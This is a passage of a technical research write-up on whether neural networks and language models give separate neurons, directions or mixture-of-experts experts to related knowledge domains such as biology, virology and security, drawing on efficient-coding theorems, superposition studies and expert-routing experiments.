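$M_{jk}$ is the weight that neuron $j$ gives to source $k$. $C$ is the total variance of the neurons' activity, which the proof holds fixed so that the network can't save energy by representing nothing. The second term is zero only if no neuron gives weight to more than one source. The code that uses the least energy therefore has at most one source per neuron, although several neurons may represent the same source.

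The result depends on the ban on negative activity. Without it, neurons wouldn't need biases, and the network could blend the sources across its neurons just as efficiently. In Whittington and colleagues' simulation of an animal moving among objects, separate groups of neurons for location and for objects formed only when the neurons used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Domains in web text aren't independent, so this result doesn't cover them. In the worked example of a million documents, biology and virology had a lift of 45.

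### Why missing combinations matter

Dorrell and colleagues replaced independence with a weaker condition. In a simple example, a network represents two uncorrelated sources that each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. It can give each source its own neuron or use one neuron that adds them.

A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average activity. Because the sources average 0, the neuron's average activity is just its bias. The variances add up to the same total in both arrangements, so only the biases differ. Two separate neurons each need a bias of 1, which costs $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The cost of the shared neuron depends on the lowest value that the sum of the sources ever reaches:

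- If both sources are at −1 on the same data point, the sum reaches −2. The neuron needs a bias of 2, which costs 4, so separate neurons are cheaper.
- If the sources never reach their minimum together and the sum goes no lower than −1.2, the bias costs only 1.44, and the shared neuron is cheaper.

Even one data point with both sources at −1 requires the neuron to have the larger bias, which then applies to every other data point. The result therefore depends much more on which combinations occur than on how often they occur.

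### The exact condition

The formal result concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that converts sources into neuron activity and must then reconstruct them exactly from that activity. The cost is the average squared activity plus a constant, $\lambda$, times the sum of the squared weights. For two sources, Theorem 2.1 of Dorrell and colleagues states that the cheapest code has separate neurons if and only if the following holds for every pair of nonzero weights, positive or negative:

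$$\Big(\min_i\,[w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2]\Big)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\,\text{cov}(s_1, s_2) \;>\; (w_1 \min_i s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min_i s_2)^2$$

Each minimum is over the data points, $i$. Each source is measured from its average, with its sign chosen so that it extends at least as far above the average as below. The left side is the squared bias of a shared neuron plus the extra variance from adding correlated sources, and the right side is the sum of the squared biases of two separate neurons. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, the optimal code has some neurons that mix the sources. With more than two sources, the sums run over all of them.

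The constant $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the condition. For a given strength of representation, the weights are smallest when the sources activate the neurons in patterns at right angles to each other. Separate neurons always meet that requirement, so their weight penalty is never higher than that of another arrangement with the same strength of representation.

Range independence is a simple special case in which the extremes of each source occur with the extremes of the other, so the data reach all four corners of the rectangle formed by the two ranges. The most efficient code then has separate neurons for each source, even if the corners are rare and the sources are strongly correlated. Dorrell and colleagues proved that range independence is also enough for sources with several dimensions, and for most other ways of measuring activity. The result for several dimensions is useful here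 because a domain contains many facts and isn't really a single number.

### Domains that are present or absent

When each domain has a value of 0 or 1, the four corners are the four groups of pages: those with both domains, only the first, only the second, and neither. Let $p_b$ and $p_v$ be the shares of pages with biology and virology, and assume both domains are rare. A neuron could mix the two domains in three ways.

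It could add them. Its activity is then lowest on pages with neither domain, and the inequality simplifies to

$$2\,w_b w_v\,p(\text{both}) > 0$$

which is true as long as at least one page contains both domains.

It could subtract virology from biology. If some pages contain only virology, its activity is lowest there, and the inequality simplifies to

$$w_v^2\,(1 - 2p_v) + 2\,w_b |w_v|\,p(\text{biology only}) > 0$$

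which is true whenever virology is on fewer than half of pages. Subtracting biology from virology gives the same result with the domains swapped.

Finally, the unit could subtract both domains, so that it is active on pages with neither. Those pages make up nearly the whole corpus, so the unit would be active far too often.

If all four piles contain pages, we should expect separate units, however strong the correlation. This applies to the worked example, where even the smallest pile, virology without biology, has 100 documents. Two separate units that each output 1 when their domain is present have a combined average squared activity of 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.021. A unit that subtracts virology from biology would output −1 on the 100 virology-only documents, so it needs a bias of 1, which applies to all million documents. Its average squared activity would be about 1.06, about 50 times as much.

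Domains that never share a document are a borderline case, because $p(\text{both})$ is zero and the two sides of the first inequality are equal. A unit that adds virology and computer security would use as much activity as two separate units. But the shared unit's patterns for the two domains overlap, so they aren't at right angles, and the penalty on the weights makes the total lower for separate units. This agrees with Whittington and colleagues' result that mutually exclusive categories should have separate neurons.

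| Relation between two rare domains | Empty piles | Predicted units |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Separate |
| Correlated | None | Separate |
| Never together | Both | Separate |
| Nested | Second domain only | Partly mixed |
| Inseparable | First only and second only | Shared |

Dorrell and colleagues also offer a geometric version of the test, which an analyst should avoid here. It uses the minimums and covariances to draw an ellipse, and predicts separate neurons if the region spanned by the data encloses that ellipse. If the minimums and covariances give an open curve instead, the paper's rule is that the sources must mix. For present-or-absent domains, the curve is open whenever lift is above 2, so this version would predict mixing for the worked example. The inequality and the range-independence result both predict separate units there, and comparing the energies directly,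 as above, supports the inequality.

### Virology nested inside biology

Now suppose that all 1,000 virology documents also contain biology, which still appears in 20,000 of the million documents. The virology-only pile is empty, so a unit that subtracts virology from biology never goes below zero and doesn't need a bias. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side of the inequality is

$$(0.020 - 0.001)^2 - 2 \times 0.00098 \approx -0.0016$$

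and the right side is $0.020^2 + 0.001^2 \approx 0.0004$. The condition fails, so the cheapest code involves some mixing.

The unit that breaks the condition responds to biology pages that contain no virology. When it is paired with a virology unit, every biology page activates only one unit, whereas virology pages previously activated two. The network can still detect biology by adding the two units' activities. Average squared activity falls from 0.021 to 0.020, of which 0.019 comes from non-viral biology and 0.001 from virology.

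However, this code needs larger weights. The non-viral biology unit has to receive both sources, and the biology output has to draw on both units, which raises the sum of squared weights from 4 to 6. Theorem 2.1 guarantees only that some amount of mixing saves energy, and here a complete switch doesn't. If each code uses its best response strengths and $\lambda$ is very small, the total costs are proportional to these figures:

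| Code | Calculation | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biology unit and virology unit | $\sqrt{0.020} + \sqrt{0.001}$ | 0.1730 |
| Non-viral biology unit and virology unit | $\sqrt{0.019} + \sqrt{2 \times 0.001}$ | 0.1826 |
| Cheapest code | $\sqrt{0.021 + 2\sqrt{0.020 \times 0.001 - 0.001^2}}$ | 0.1724 |

The optimal codes are much closer to the first than to the second. In one, virology has its own unit, and the biology unit responds about 19% less strongly on virology pages than on other biology pages. In others, the virology unit also responds weakly to other biology pages. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the mixing further.

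When the condition fails, then, virology still gets a unit that is wholly or mostly its own, but the network represents biology differently on virology pages. The difference would matter to a developer who switched off the virology unit. With two fully separate units, the network would still represent the biology on a virology page. With the non-viral biology unit, it would represent none of it, and with the version of the most efficient code described above, it would represent about 81%.

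Mixing also reduces the total cost by only about 0.4%. Training might not find the mixed code, and a small change in the other pressures on the network could outweigh the saving. The theorem determines which code is better but not by how much, so an analyst who uses it should also calculate the size of the saving.

### Tests on trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the condition on the kind of network it describes. When they built a dataset that just satisfied the inequality, then removed one critical data point, the neurons went from separate to mixed. Across many other datasets, the inequality correctly predicted which ones would produce separate neurons, while a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

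They then tried networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a network received a nine-by-nine image with one pixel lit and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The network had 25 hidden ReLU neurons, and training penalized both activity and weights. When every combination of "what" and "where" occurred, each neuron specialized in one or the other. Without the ReLUs and penalties, the neurons mixed the two.

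The team changed the data in three ways:

- Cutting a corner, by removing combinations near one extreme of both sources, produced mixed neurons. Removing only the corner point itself wasn't enough, but removing more than that was.
- Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle, did not force mixing, even when it took one point from every corner.
- Duplicating combinations along a diagonal made what and where correlated without removing anything, and caused less mixing than corner cutting that created the same amount of statistical dependence.

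Two autoencoders showed the same pattern. One was a small nonlinear network with three sources and six neurons in its middle layer, and the other learned from 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six ways. In both, removing data from the corners reduced specialization much more than removing data from the middle or adding correlation did. These experiments are the best evidence that the idea applies beyond linear networks. The dependence on a single data point doesn't carry over exactly, though, because the what-and-where network still specialized when a corner point was missing.

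In an experiment that more closely parallels a mixed web corpus, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear networks to track an animal's position and its distance from a reward in many simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the rest it was always in one of two places. The networks kept separate neurons for position and reward distance as the share of two-place rooms grew, and mixed the two in the same neurons only when every room was of that kind. By analogy, a minority of pages that break the usual pairing of two domains might be enough to keep the domains' units separate.

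The same paper describes how leaving out a variable can mislead a test of these predictions. The team trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron specialized in one object. When they analyzed the neurons using only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to mix those two. An analyst who labels virology and chemistry but not medicine could similarly mistake a medicine neuron for a mixture of virology and chemistry.

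### Nonlinear neurons

The proofs assume that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a bias. In October 2026, Whittington and colleagues corrected their paper after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in one of its proofs. Their second theorem, on networks that must predict data exactly, had omitted the linearity assumption and is false without it.

The counterexample has two independent sources, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Four neurons represent the positive and negative parts of the sum and the difference of the sources. For example, one neuron outputs $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Every neuron depends on both sources, so the code is completely mixed, but it still allows exact prediction. It uses 2/3 of a unit of energy, half the 4/3 used by the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

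Dorrell and colleagues stated the linear assumption in their theorem, so the theorem remains valid, but real language models have nonlinear neurons. The counterexample saves energy by removing biases. A domain that is absent from most pages doesn't need a bias, so removing biases saves less energy there. This suggests that the counterexample matters less for rare domains, though nobody seems to have proved a nonlinear version of the theorem for them.

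A neuron's depth in the network may also matter. In the nonlinear networks that Whittington and colleagues trained on labeled data, neurons in early layers mixed the sources, but mixing gradually decreased towards the output. A test on a language model should therefore cover several layers.

### Applying the theory to language models

*Range, not Independence* and its predecessor are about small networks with explicit energy penalties. Language models differ from these networks in several ways, some of which affect the prediction more than others.

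The most serious difference is probably that developers rarely penalize activity when they train language models, though they usually penalize large weights. In this theory, only the activity penalty favors separate neurons over other arrangements. The weight penalty is equally low for any code that gives the domains orthogonal patterns, even if each pattern is spread over thousands of neurons. Many language models also use activation functions that allow negative outputs. An ordinary language model might therefore represent virology and chemistry in separate directions without giving either its own neurons.

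Work on other networks suggests that the constraints matter. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that a penalty inspired by noise in brain cells led networks to develop separate pathways for separate parts of a task. When the inputs were mixed together, the networks also learned to unmix them in as few layers as possible. The result closest to language comes from *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, which found that banning negative activity was essential for forming units that respond to particular concepts. That model learned concepts from sequences of words, but it is a model of brain regions, and its units represent concepts much narrower than a domain.

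The theorem also assumes that the network receives each source separately, but a language model receives words, many of which belong to several domains. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to sources that arrive in overlapping patterns. It finds that overlap can make the most efficient code mix sources that would otherwise be separate, and can occasionally separate sources that would otherwise be mixed. Virology and chemistry share many words, so their input patterns probably overlap, and they could share units even if all four piles contain pages. Applying the extended condition requires a measure of this overlap in addition to the page counts.

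Another difference is that the autoencoder must recover every source exactly. A language model only has to predict the next token, which it does imperfectly, and nothing requires it to record how much virology a page contains. Dorrell and colleagues tested the effect of allowing errors, using a dataset of four corner points, one with a probability of 1% and the others 33% each. With a heavy penalty on errors, the neurons represented the sources separately. With a lighter penalty, the network tolerated an error on the rare point, and its neurons mixed the sources. Virology-only documents in the worked example make up 0.01% of the corpus, which makes them a hundred times rarer than that point.

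A linear unit that subtracts some virology from biology would go negative on a virology-only page, so it needs a bias on every page. A unit with a ReLU outputs zero there instead, and the network reconstructs that page slightly wrongly. The prediction for a real network should therefore depend on how common the rare combinations are and how much an error on them matters, and a single page shouldn't reverse it.

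The theory also describes the best possible code in a network with more neurons than sources. Training may not find that code, and a language model probably has to represent far more things than it has neurons, which changes the prediction again.

### Consequences for interpretability tools

A similar range condition applies to sparse autoencoders, such as the one that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out which sets of features can be stable in an ideal sparse autoencoder. A feature that is active only when another is active can't be part of the best solution, unless the two are identical. In the paper's example, a "labrador" feature would be active only when "dog" is, so the autoencoder instead makes the two features exclusive, and "dog" is inactive on labradors.

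Similarly, even if a language model had a unit for all of biology, a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activity would tend to learn one feature for virology and another for biology without virology. An analyst could easily take this as confirmation that the model separates the two domains, even though the autoencoder produced the split.

Dorrell checked the condition on a sparse autoencoder for the small version of GPT-2. Among about 3,700 features, or 14 million pairs, no pair broke the condition on the web text used to train the autoencoder, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loanwords, which is rarely active in English, was active so widely on French text that another feature never appeared without it. Because two features can be nested in one corpus and not in another, an analyst should measure domains and features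 on the same kind of text.

### Mislabeled and rare pages

Labeling errors are a bigger problem for this theory than for lift or NMI, because one page in an otherwise empty pile can reverse the prediction. In the earlier labeling example, errors put more than 1,000 pages in a virology-only pile that should have been empty. Almost any automatic labeler will put at least a few pages in every pile, so an analyst who applied the condition directly to those labels would predict separate units for every pair of rare domains, whatever the corpus contained.

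Reading the pages in the small piles is therefore essential. If a pile has thousands of pages, a random sample will show whether errors could account for all of it. Whether a pile is empty can also depend on definitions. No page can contain virology without biology if "biology" means the whole science of living things, but some pages can if it means only general biology, as in the worked example.

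The choice between documents and passages as data points also affects which combinations of domains are missing. If two domains appear in exactly the same documents but always in different passages, the theory predicts shared units when the data points are documents and separate units when they are passages. Passages are probably closer to what the theory means by a data point, because a language model makes a prediction at every token, although the network can also use earlier passages.

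It makes sense to calculate the prediction twice, once with all the pages that survive checking and once without any pile below a stated size, such as 0.01% of the corpus. If both predict separate units, labeling errors and rare pages are unlikely to have produced the result. If they disagree, as they would in the worked example if a slightly higher cutoff removed the 100 virology-only documents, the corpus doesn't settle the question, and the analyst should record the pair as undecided before looking inside a network.

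## Predicting shared directions when features outnumber dimensions

The range condition assumes that a network has more neurons than sources, but a language model probably has fewer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A dimension is one of the numbers that make up a layer's activity. A feature is any property of the text that the network represents, such as a word, a fact or a domain. When features outnumber dimensions, they can't each have their own dimension, so some have to overlap. This overlap, called superposition, changes which domains we should expect to find together.

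### Signal and interference

In the usual simplified model, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, which is a list of $m$ numbers, one per dimension. The activity on a page is the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read off feature $i$, a decoder multiplies the activity by $w_i$ number by number, adds up the products, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies a ReLU:

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

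Here $f_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\hat{f}_i$ is the decoder's estimate. The signal comes from the feature itself, and the interference from every other feature on the page whose direction overlaps with $w_i$.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that stores red, green and blue in two dimensions. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only red is present, the outputs for green and blue are −0.5, and the ReLU turns both into zero. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is present at a time. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, so white has the same representation as black.

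The same paper proves that if $n$ features are independent and their directions are well spread out, the decoder will very probably identify every feature on a page when the number present is at most on the order of $m/\log n$. For $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, that ratio is about 300, though the proof gives the limit only up to a constant factor. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if each page contains only a few of them.

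### Why unrelated features can share space

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the standard account in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct made-up features. When most features were present at once, the networks stored the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, often in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Two opposite features interfere only when both are present, so features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference.

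On this account, two domains might share a neuron because they are unrelated. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra. They call this incidental interference, as distinct from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also covered features that tend to occur together. The networks gave these features directions at right angles if there was room. If there wasn't, they placed the directions close together, so that each feature raised the other's output. With even less room, they stored a single blend of the features. Later summaries often leave this out and describe all interference as noise.

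The worked example of a million documents shows both kinds of sharing when a network has only one dimension for two domains. Of the 1,000 virology documents, 900 also contain biology and none contain security. The table gives the total squared error over all documents.

| Weights for the larger domain and virology | Biology and virology | Security and virology |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions (1 and −1) | 1,800 | 0 |
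| Larger domain only (1 and 0) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Same direction (1 and 2/3, with a virology bias of −2/3) | 822 | 1,444 |

If biology and virology have opposite directions, the 900 documents on both produce no activity, so the decoder misses both domains and makes two errors per document. Security and virology never appear in the same document, so they can share the dimension without error. For biology and virology, sharing the same direction is the best of the three options. The decoder still makes mistakes, such as overestimating biology when both are present, but fewer than if virology were left out. With a second dimension, each domain could have its own, which would eliminate the errors.

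### Related words in Wikipedia text

Real text has many features with a complicated pattern of correlations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common ones such as prepositions. They then represented each window of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of these words appeared in it. This gave 1,621,198 windows for training and 180,133 for testing. They trained an autoencoder with a ReLU on its output to compress each list to $m$ numbers and reconstruct it.

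With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions. The team plotted the directions with UMAP, a method that places neighbors in a high-dimensional space near each other on a flat map. Sports, proper names, verbs and other categories formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the team added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

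One cluster contained words about science, with separate smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. This is the closest result to the domains discussed here, although the paper doesn't mention a group for virology. The maps show which words are neighbors, but they don't measure how much the chemistry and biology directions overlap. The clusters don't seem to come from the choice of map, since two other plotting methods also produced them. They also appeared in the Reddit-linked pages of OpenWebText, with windows of ten records.

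Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued that superposition alone doesn't explain where feature directions lie, citing the circle formed by the directions for the days of the week. Prieto and colleagues later found a similar circle for the months. In WikiText, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the autoencoder's month directions followed the same order. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards those of the months they appear with.

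### Why interference can help

"Christmas" is more likely to appear in a window that contains "December". A decoder that partly uses "December" to estimate "Christmas" will therefore often be right, which makes this interference constructive. When "Christmas" appeared alone in the input, the autoencoder's output for it was only 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In 81% of the test windows containing "Christmas", the other words brought the output closer to 1. "Beatles" depended even more on its context. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct it alone, but explained more than half of its variation across real windows. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the output at zero in many windows that contained related words but not "Beatles".

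Weight decay favors this arrangement because it needs much smaller weights. If every word has to produce its own signal, each direction needs a length of about 1, and the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, $d$. The alternative is to keep only the $m$ strongest patterns of words that rise and fall together, which is what principal component analysis (PCA) does. The squared weights then add up to

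$$\|W\|_F^2 = m$$

With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the squared lengths of the word directions sum to 200 instead of 10,000. Each direction is shorter, and the words that co-occur with a given word make up much of its missing signal. If the $m$ patterns captured the data completely, those co-occurring words would supply exactly the missing fraction, $1 - \|w_i\|^2$. Real text doesn't fit so few patterns exactly, and a word is reconstructed poorly when it appears with words it rarely occurs with.

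The argument requires features to be correlated. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in a similar autoencoder with independent features. Strong weight decay made it drop the rare features and keep the common ones, because it could not use other features to approximate the rare ones. For domains, the two results suggest that weight decay would make a network lose a rare, isolated subject but represent virology using the directions for biology.

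Words that the autoencoder stored poorly, explaining little of their variation, also formed clusters by meaning. These included many of the science words at 200 dimensions. Finding virology words next to biology words in a network would therefore not show that the network stores much information about virology.

### How the arrangement changes with more dimensions

Prieto and colleagues used a smaller example to show when each arrangement appears. They generated documents with 12 features, which stood for the months. Each document had a position on a circle, and features near that position were more likely to be present. They then trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions:

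- With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, with correlated features next to each other.
- With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in the 2022 account. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs.
- With 12, every feature had its own dimension, and the circle disappeared.

An autoencoder without a ReLU kept the features in a circle until it had nearly enough dimensions for all of them, because it couldn't filter out the interference between opposite pairs. So whether related features point the same way depends on how many dimensions the model has relative to its features, as well as on the data.

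Some groups need more dimensions than others before their words stop overlapping. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the months moved to separate directions as dimensions were added, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped. We expect virology to keep overlapping with its neighbors after more common subjects have separated.

Longer windows strengthened the co-occurrence patterns among words and let a decoder without a ReLU recover more of the reconstruction. Twenty paragraphs of Wikipedia are probably longer than the average web page, so these experiments may overstate how closely words cluster when a network learns from short pages.

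### Predictions for the four domains

Work on word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers, connects these directions to lift. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study embeddings that learn only from how often pairs of words share a stretch of text. Under the theory's assumptions, and with enough dimensions, the product of two words' directions depends on their lift, $L$:

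$$w_i \cdot w_j = \frac{2(L-1)}{L+1}$$

This product is 0 for independent words, approaches 2 for words that appear together far more often than chance, and is −2 for words that never appear together. If we treat domains as words, biology and virology have a document-level lift of 45 and a product of 1.91, while virology and security have a lift of 0 and a product of −2. For windows of five randomly packed documents, the products are 1.62 and −0.21. Packing therefore lowers the product for biology and virology only slightly, but brings the product for virology and security close to 0. With fewer dimensions, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole table of pairs.

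Two words can have similar directions even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, and at moderate numbers of dimensions the months' directions still formed a circle. This happened because many other words also depend on the time of year, and each month still appeared with the words for its season. Virology and chemistry could likewise keep similar directions after a developer deleted every page that mixes them, because both would still appear with "protein" and "concentration". An analyst who counts only pages containing both domains would miss this similarity.

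The table sets these predictions beside those from range independence. Its middle column assumes that all four piles contain pages, unless it says otherwise.

| Pair | More neurons than sources (range independence) | More features than dimensions (superposition) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and general biology | Separate units, or partly mixed if no page has virology alone | Similar directions |
| Biology and chemistry | Separate units | Similar directions if lift is well above 1 |
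| Virology and chemistry | Separate units | Similar directions if they share pages or vocabulary |
| Virology and security | Separate units | Opposite or overlapping directions, at little cost |

Superposition allows virology and security to share dimensions but doesn't require them to. Virology is unrelated to thousands of other subjects, any of which could share its dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks on each of several kinds of data and checked whether the same features overlapped each time. The correlation between runs was only about 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated, but between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. Virology's overlap with biology should therefore recur from one training run to the next, while an overlap with security might not.

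The word "virus" complicates the pairing of virology and security because both fields use it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the embedding of "tie" was a sum of several directions, including one close to clothing words and one close to words for competition records. "Virus" could similarly combine a medical direction with a computing one. An experimenter who looked up only that word might mistake shared vocabulary for an overlap between the two fields.

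### What decides between the two predictions

The theories differ on which page counts matter. If 100 of 1,000 virology pages contain no biology, those 100 are enough under range independence to make separate units more efficient. In the superposition account, they matter about as much as any other 100 pages, so the 900 that do contain biology have more influence on the outcome.

In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, penalizing large weights favors directions at right angles, but in the word experiments it pushed the directions for related words together. The effects differ because Dorrell and colleagues require the network to recover every source exactly, and separating two overlapping directions takes larger output weights. An autoencoder with too few dimensions can't recover everything, so it can leave some errors and keep its weights smaller by using related words as substitutes for each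 other.

Four conditions therefore favor separate units: spare dimensions, a penalty on activity, activity that cannot be negative, and a large penalty for every error. Language models mostly lack these conditions, and Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open models. Virology and biology are therefore more likely to have similar directions in an ordinary language model.

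Both theories could be right about different features in the same network. Whether a page concerns biology is a single, fairly common feature, and a network might well give it its own direction. The thousands of separate facts in virology are much rarer, and these are the features that compete for the limited dimensions. Prieto and colleagues don't offer a full mathematical account of when each arrangement occurs, so an analyst can't yet calculate where the boundary between the two falls for a given domain.

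### From words and autoencoders to domains and neurons

The prediction applies results about words to whole domains, but domains behave differently because each has many directions rather than one. "Similar directions" therefore has to mean that the space used by virology overlaps with the space used by biology. The facts within each domain also need to stay distinct. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network had two sets of correlated features and enough dimensions, the features within each set were almost at right angles. In a network like that, virology would overlap mainly with unrelated subjects, so a developer could remove it with relatively little damage to biology.

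The autoencoder's task also differs from next-token prediction. The autoencoder must reconstruct every word in its window, so any word that makes another more likely is useful. A language model has many layers in which to separate domains that lead to different words. Prieto and colleagues partly addressed this difference by training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the same Wikipedia text. The transformer also produced clusters and a circle of months, but it was trained to identify which words had appeared so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to next-token prediction.

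Directions can also form a pattern that co-occurrence doesn't explain. In another experiment, the team trained a network to predict whether one American city lay north, south, east or west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, yet the network learned directions for the cities' coordinates because the task required them. If chemistry and biology have similar directions in a language model, the reason could be that they require similar reasoning.

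The largest gap in this prediction is that the angle between two domains' directions doesn't determine whether they share neurons. Suppose virology has the direction (1, 0) and security (0, 1), so each uses one neuron. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still at right angles, but both neurons now respond to both domains. If we rotate the weights to match, the network's output doesn't change. The autoencoders in the word experiments have no ReLU on their compressed layer, so nothing ties a direction to a particular neuron, and the clusters don't show which words would share a neuron.

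This freedom disappears in a layer whose activity can't be negative, as Dorrell and colleagues explain in *Convex Efficient Coding*. If the dot product of two nonnegative activity patterns is zero, no neuron is active in both, and if it is positive, at least one is. Similar patterns in such a layer therefore imply shared neurons, though the overlap could come from a few strongly active neurons or thousands of weakly active ones.

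Elhage and colleagues tested a layer of this kind with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several. But the features were independent, and the task gave the network no reason to use the layer's ReLU unless it had to. The experiment shows that rarity alone can produce shared neurons, but not whether virology would share them with biology or with an unrelated subject.

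## Testing the predictions on trained networks

Mixture-of-experts models are convenient for testing these predictions. An experimenter can record which experts the router activates for a page on viruses and for a page on software patches, then delete some experts and see what the model can no longer do.

### Experts in ordinary models

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a standard model of this kind on 1 trillion tokens to compare with a modified one. Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which process each token. To find out what the experts respond to, the team took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents and grouped those that had gone to similar experts, forming 32 clusters. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote a short description of each cluster.

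In the standard model, the clusters grouped tokens by type of word. One contained prepositions, another proper names and another definite articles. The tokens of a single document were therefore spread across many clusters. The word "of" on a virology page probably went to mostly the same experts as "of" on a security page, and to different experts than the word "virus" next to it.

The team also tested whether the model could answer questions on a subject using only the experts most active on it. For each subject in the MMLU exams, such as biology, they ranked the experts by the average probability the router assigned them on sample questions, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones. With all its experts, the standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU. Its score fell by about 10 percentage points when it kept 25% of the experts and by about 15 when it kept 12.5%. The larger drop left it at about 27%,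 barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The test shows that the most active experts aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't show that knowledge of biology is spread across most of the experts, or where it is stored. If experts specialize by kind of word, deleting three-quarters of them also removes much of the model's grammar. A model that can't process prepositions will fail a biology exam even if its knowledge of biology is intact.

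One possible cause is load balancing, a term that developers add to the loss to keep all the experts in use. Training software often calculates it over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of one document towards different experts. The standard model in this comparison seems to have used a version calculated over many documents, which should weaken this effect, but its experts still specialized by word.

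In larger models, experts specialize somewhat by subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the pretrained models Intern-S2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In every layer, they copied the eight experts whose use on a biosecurity corpus most exceeded their use on general web text. Before any further training, the copies received 17% to 27% of the router's weight on biosecurity text. An even spread would have given eight experts about 3%, or 6% in Gemma 4, which has fewer experts.

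Some experts in ordinary models therefore seem to respond more to one subject than to others, though this falls well short of specialization. The figure probably overstates the preference for biology itself, because the team chose the experts whose use differed most and because a specialist corpus differs from web pages in style as well as subject.

If range independence holds, virology and security should have separate experts. But in the standard model, a word's grammatical role seems to matter more than its domain. That's plausible, because grammar helps predict almost every token, while domain matters mainly for specialized ones.

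### Experts chosen document by document

The modified model, EMO, adds one rule during training, which is that all the tokens in a document must share a pool of experts. The router averages its probabilities, $p_t$, over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\text{pool} = \text{the top } d \text{ experts by } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Each token then gets its experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly by document, from eight experts to all 127 that the router can choose. One more expert is always active. The training data has no subject labels.

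This rule was enough to make the experts group by subject. The clusters now matched subjects such as health and medicine, US politics, and film and book reviews, and tokens from the same document usually fell into the same cluster. Keeping only 25% of the experts lowered performance by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. On MMLU, the model scored 42.8% with all the experts, 41.4% with 25% of them, and 39.9% with 12.5%. The full model performed about as well as the standard one overall, though slightly worse on school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). A network can therefore group its experts by subject with little loss in performance, but ordinary training did not strongly favor this grouping.

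The team also tried introducing the rule late, training a standard model on 1 trillion tokens and then applying the rule for only a further 50 billion. Keeping 25% of the experts then lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by 6.9. Since 5% more training recovered much of the grouping, the standard model may already have represented subjects in a form that the router could use. But 50 billion tokens is also enough text to teach a network a lot that it didn't know before.

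EMO's rule gives each document one pool of experts, so co-occurrence directly affects how the experts are grouped. The pool for a page on vaccine manufacturing must serve its virology, biology and chemistry. Domains that share many documents should therefore end up with overlapping pools, while virology and security can have separate ones. If EMO's experts closely followed the lift between domains, that would show that the rule works, but not what networks do without it.

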